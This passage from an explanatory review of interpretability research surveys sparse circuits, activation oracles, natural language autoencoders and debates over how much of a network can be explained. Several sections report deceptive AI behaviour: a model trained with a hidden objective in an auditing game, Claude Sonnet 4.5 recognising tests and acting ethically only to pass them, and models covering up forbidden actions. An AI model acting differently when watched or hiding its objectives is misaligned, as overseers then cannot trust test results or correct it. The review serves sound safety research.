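Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but a less capable model. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gives both smaller circuits and a more capable model, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect the method to produce models that compete with the best dense ones.

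They therefore also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with small networks called bridges to translate activations between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A test on a second task had a weaker effect. These preliminary results show that the translated change affects the dense model's output, but they don't show that the dense model has the same circuit.

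The small circuits may not be faithful even to the sparse models. The search favours circuits that do the task with few parts, whether or not they reproduce the full model's behaviour, so it could find a subset of neurons that solves the task differently from the full model. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results and presents evidence that the circuits do differ from the model's real computation. The bracket circuit is better supported than most because it predicted mistakes that the full model then made.

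Another way to judge these models is to examine their weights one at a time, without first choosing a task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) does this for both sparse and dense models, including the smallest Pythia model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of the dense models. This supports the idea that sparse training simplifies the network itself. But a single weight can contribute differently to many circuits, so explaining it is only a first step toward explaining what the network does.

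## What these methods have been used for, and how much of a network they explain

The best-explained circuits in large language models each cover a single behaviour. Explaining one behaviour may still be enough to answer some questions that developers can't answer by testing a model from outside. For example, if a model behaves well in every test, they may want to know whether it has a motive that the tests missed, or whether it behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested.

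### Searching for a hidden objective

In a 2025 exercise called an auditing game, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective, and teams then tried to find out what it was. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the model as a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a single motivation behind dozens of odd behaviours, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. To win, an auditor had to identify that motivation, not just list the behaviours.

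Some interpretability tools enabled auditors to win by helping them trace the odd behaviours back to the training data that had caused them, so their success also depended on access to that data. This approach might work less well in practice, because real training data might contain very few harmful examples, or no particular examples might be responsible.

An implanted objective may also be easier to find than one that arises naturally. The narrow training used to implant it tends to leave the activations with unusual content unrelated to the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place.

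### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

A more practical example comes from Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

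Anthropic's researchers looked for a direction that represented being tested. They took the difference between the model's activations on prompts about being in a test and its activations on prompts about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this vector from the model's activations during the tests, the model showed misaligned behaviour roughly 8% of the time.

This is good evidence that the 0% was misleading, and the tests alone could not have shown what the model would do if it were less aware of being tested. The 8% is harder to interpret, because subtracting the vector only partly suppressed that awareness and may have changed other things too. The method was simple. It used the same kind of difference between activations as a mean-difference probe, and needed no circuit or sparse autoencoder.

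### Activation oracles

Researchers need to know what they are looking for before they can subtract a vector. Some newer tools instead describe activations in words. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Its training includes answering questions whose answers are known from the text that produced the activations, and predicting the tokens near a given activation.

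Anthropic demonstrated oracles on a model trained to play the game Taboo, in which it hints at a secret word without writing it. An auditor can ask which concepts are active as the model begins its reply, and pick out any that don't appear in the conversation.

Oracles have been less successful elsewhere. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that their answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and that they gave confident but invented details when asked for specifics. Many apparent successes had a simpler explanation. An oracle learns to predict nearby text, so it can paraphrase that text without revealing more about the model's state. It can also answer from facts stored in its own weights. In one experiment on censored facts, described in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, the oracle answered more readily when it received no activations.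 The researchers attribute these problems to the training data and methods, and remain optimistic about the approach.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) recommends oracles mainly for complex, open-ended questions, such as why a model abandoned a line of reasoning.

### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle needs training questions with known answers, and nobody knows most of what an activation vector contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this problem by judging a description by whether a second model can rebuild the vector from it. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation vector $h$ into a description $z$, and the reconstructor turns $z$ back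 into a vector. Training minimizes

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2\big]$$

where AR is the reconstructor. It proceeds as follows:

1. Another model writes summaries of many pieces of text. The verbalizer learns to produce each summary from the activation vector at the end of the text, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. Without this step, the verbalizer produces nonsense.
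2. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each new activation vector.
3. The reconstructor rebuilds the vector from each description, and training adjusts it to reduce the error.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write the descriptions that gave the smallest errors. A penalty keeps its writing from drifting too far from ordinary language.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat with new vectors.

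The first step alone typically explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and full training raised this to between 60% and 80%. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which suggests that the descriptions had not become a private code between the two copies.

This procedure does not require descriptions to be true, and many contain invented details. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a specific source that the text did not mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable than specific claims, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that did not. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they have no similar check for claims about the model's reasoning.

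Researchers can, however, edit a description and see whether the model's behavior changes. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit from the previous section. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations at the line break. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme, usually to "mouse" or "house". In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but according to the system prompt, even numbers would be rewarded. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model choose odd numbers more often, even though the edit did not name a number. These results are evidence that the model uses at least some of the information in the descriptions.

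NLAs also helped researchers trace why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLAs' descriptions referred to the other language well before the reply began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

In the auditing game, automated auditors with NLAs found the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Auditors without NLAs succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

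Anthropic has used NLAs to look for signs that a model recognises a test without saying so. In one simulated scenario, the model could have blackmailed an engineer but did not. Its written reasoning contained no suspicion, but one NLA description of its activations read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." Anthropic found similar signs on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The signs became less frequent when the researchers made test scenarios more realistic, as they should if the method works. But the verbalizer is a copy of a capable model, so it might recognise a test from what the activations reveal about the prompt, even if the original model had not.

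### Does reading activations help to predict behaviour?

If these tools reveal why a model did something, they should help people predict what it would do with a different prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?*, using behaviour that nobody had planted. Several of them had also helped develop oracles and NLAs.

One of their examples is a short program containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down and adds the second, so `randomNum(10, 2)` gives a number from 2 to 11. The language model Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, it made the mistake in only one of 30 responses, which showed that the misleading names had caused the error.

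An automated investigator found thousands of such behaviours and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. The researchers then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. An edit counted as a cause if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as a false lead if the change was at most 15 points. They gave Opus either the conversation alone or the conversation plus up to five queries to an oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder.

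None of the three tools improved Opus's predictions. This held for both models under study, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions instead. The tools sometimes gave Opus useful information, but misled it about as often. Their outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt in question, but rarely connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions explicitly named the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

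This is strong evidence against relying on these tools to explain ordinary behaviour. It is weaker evidence about hidden motives, because the causes in this test were always in the prompt, where a capable reader might find them without the tools. Opus also wasn't allowed to change the model's activations, since that would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The test therefore provides little evidence about patching or steering.

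One reply is that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, not to decide between them. But Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which an NLA had suggested a hypothesis, including the replies in Russian. They found that Opus could guess each hypothesis from a description of the behaviour alone.

Different tools also give different readings. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an oracle's answers and an NLA's descriptions of the same activations shared only a minority of their concepts. Both could be partly right, since one vector can represent many things, but a user would have little basis for choosing between them.

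### Should researchers aim for a complete account?

Researchers disagree about whether to keep pursuing a complete account of how a network works. The best argument for doing so is that partial methods can't rule out deception. If researchers inspect 90% of a network and find no sign of it, it could still be in the other 10%. Testing the model from outside can also miss deception, because a model may behave differently when it isn't being tested. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

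In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that such an account is also more feasible than most researchers think. Cammarata helped find the circuit in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread a car feature over dog neurons, but now considers that interpretation a mistake because no later neuron uses the combination. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, but with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

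On this view, many neurons that seem polysemantic started with one meaning and gained related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who examined the neuron only after training might think it combined unrelated things. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, and that only 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

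If this is right, researchers could study neurons directly instead of training a second network to separate their meanings. But the essay presents it as a working hypothesis, and the compound-word neurons in the Pythia models are hard to explain this way because they responded to many unrelated phrases. Knowing what each neuron responds to would also not explain how billions of weights combine those responses into an answer.

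Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has taken the other side. In December 2025 it announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability, which means choosing problems that matter for safety and measuring progress on tasks with a clear result. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* uses the success with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example, because years of work towards near-complete understanding had contributed almost nothing to it.

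Nanda's other example was the team's work on sparse autoencoders. The team spent the first half of 2024 trying to make the autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, and learned little about whether they were useful. It learned more by trying them on practical tasks, where it could compare them with linear probes. The best argument for this approach is that researchers can easily be wrong about an explanation, and a task with a measurable result can reveal the mistake. Nanda still sees a place for curiosity-driven research, but wants researchers to check after about two weeks whether it has led to anything they can test.

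The practical approach depends on choosing good tasks, because a method may do well on a task researchers can measure today and still fail on the problem it stands in for, such as detecting deception in a much more capable model. Proponents of complete understanding can also reply that a simple method worked on Sonnet 4.5 because the model happened to use a convenient direction to represent being tested, which another model might not do.

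Some critics doubt that a complete explanation is possible. Features may not all be directions. Thousands of different explanations of the small XOR network passed the same tests, so there may be no single correct one. Cammarata replies that the general pessimism came from badly designed early networks and weak tools. Another possible reply is that an explanation can be complete at a higher level, as the clock algorithm explains modular addition without describing every weight.

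### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long been the best-known advocate of fully understanding a network's mechanisms. Its main aim was to do this by splitting the network into interpretable components and describing how they interact. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

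One reason for using these methods is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so reading a model's written reasoning may catch fewer problems in future. Another reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

Lindsey also acknowledges that a complete account has proved difficult, while translating activations into text looks more feasible. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools, but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. That caution fits the results of Karvonen and colleagues.

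### How much has been explained?

Nobody has a complete account of any large language model, and there is no agreed way to measure how close researchers are. The available figures count different things:

| What researchers measured | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons understood quite well by 2020 | InceptionV1 | About 3,000 of 10,000 |
| Neuron poles with one main job | Qwen3-32B | About 90% |
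| Variance explained by sparse autoencoders | Claude 3 Sonnet, one layer | At least 65% |
| Variance explained by NLA descriptions | Three Claude models, one layer each | 60% to 80% |
| Prompts on which attribution graphs gave satisfying insight | Claude 3.5 Haiku and similar models | About a quarter |

None of these figures is the share of a model's computation that someone can explain. Cammarata notes that the figure for neurons depends on how many weak activations researchers include and on what they count as one job. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

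Explained variance gives the most weight to the parts of a layer's activations that vary most, which may not be the parts that affect the model's behavior most. Suppose 99% of a layer's variance comes from the topic of the text and 1% from a direction that determines whether the model refuses a request. A reconstruction that loses only the refusal direction would score 99%, but a model using that reconstruction would no longer refuse correctly.

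Researchers can instead measure how much a reconstruction harms the model's predictions. If $L_{\text{model}}$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{rebuilt}}$ its loss with the reconstruction, and $L_{\text{removed}}$ its loss with the layer's activations removed, the share of performance preserved is

$$\frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{rebuilt}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Suppose the normal loss is 2.0 and the reconstruction raises it to 2.3. If setting the activations to zero gives a loss of 5.0, the reconstruction scores 90%. If replacing them with their averages gives 2.6, the same reconstruction scores only 50%. Both scores are averages over a body of text, so a reconstruction could score well and still fail completely on a rare but dangerous kind of request.

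Barez and colleagues propose a framework that assesses claims on five dimensions, but they still list evaluation among the field's open problems. One difficulty is that an exact copy of the network would get a perfect score on either measure of accuracy without explaining anything, so a measure of understanding must also account for how simple the explanation is. Researchers have not agreed on how much accuracy to give up for a simpler explanation.
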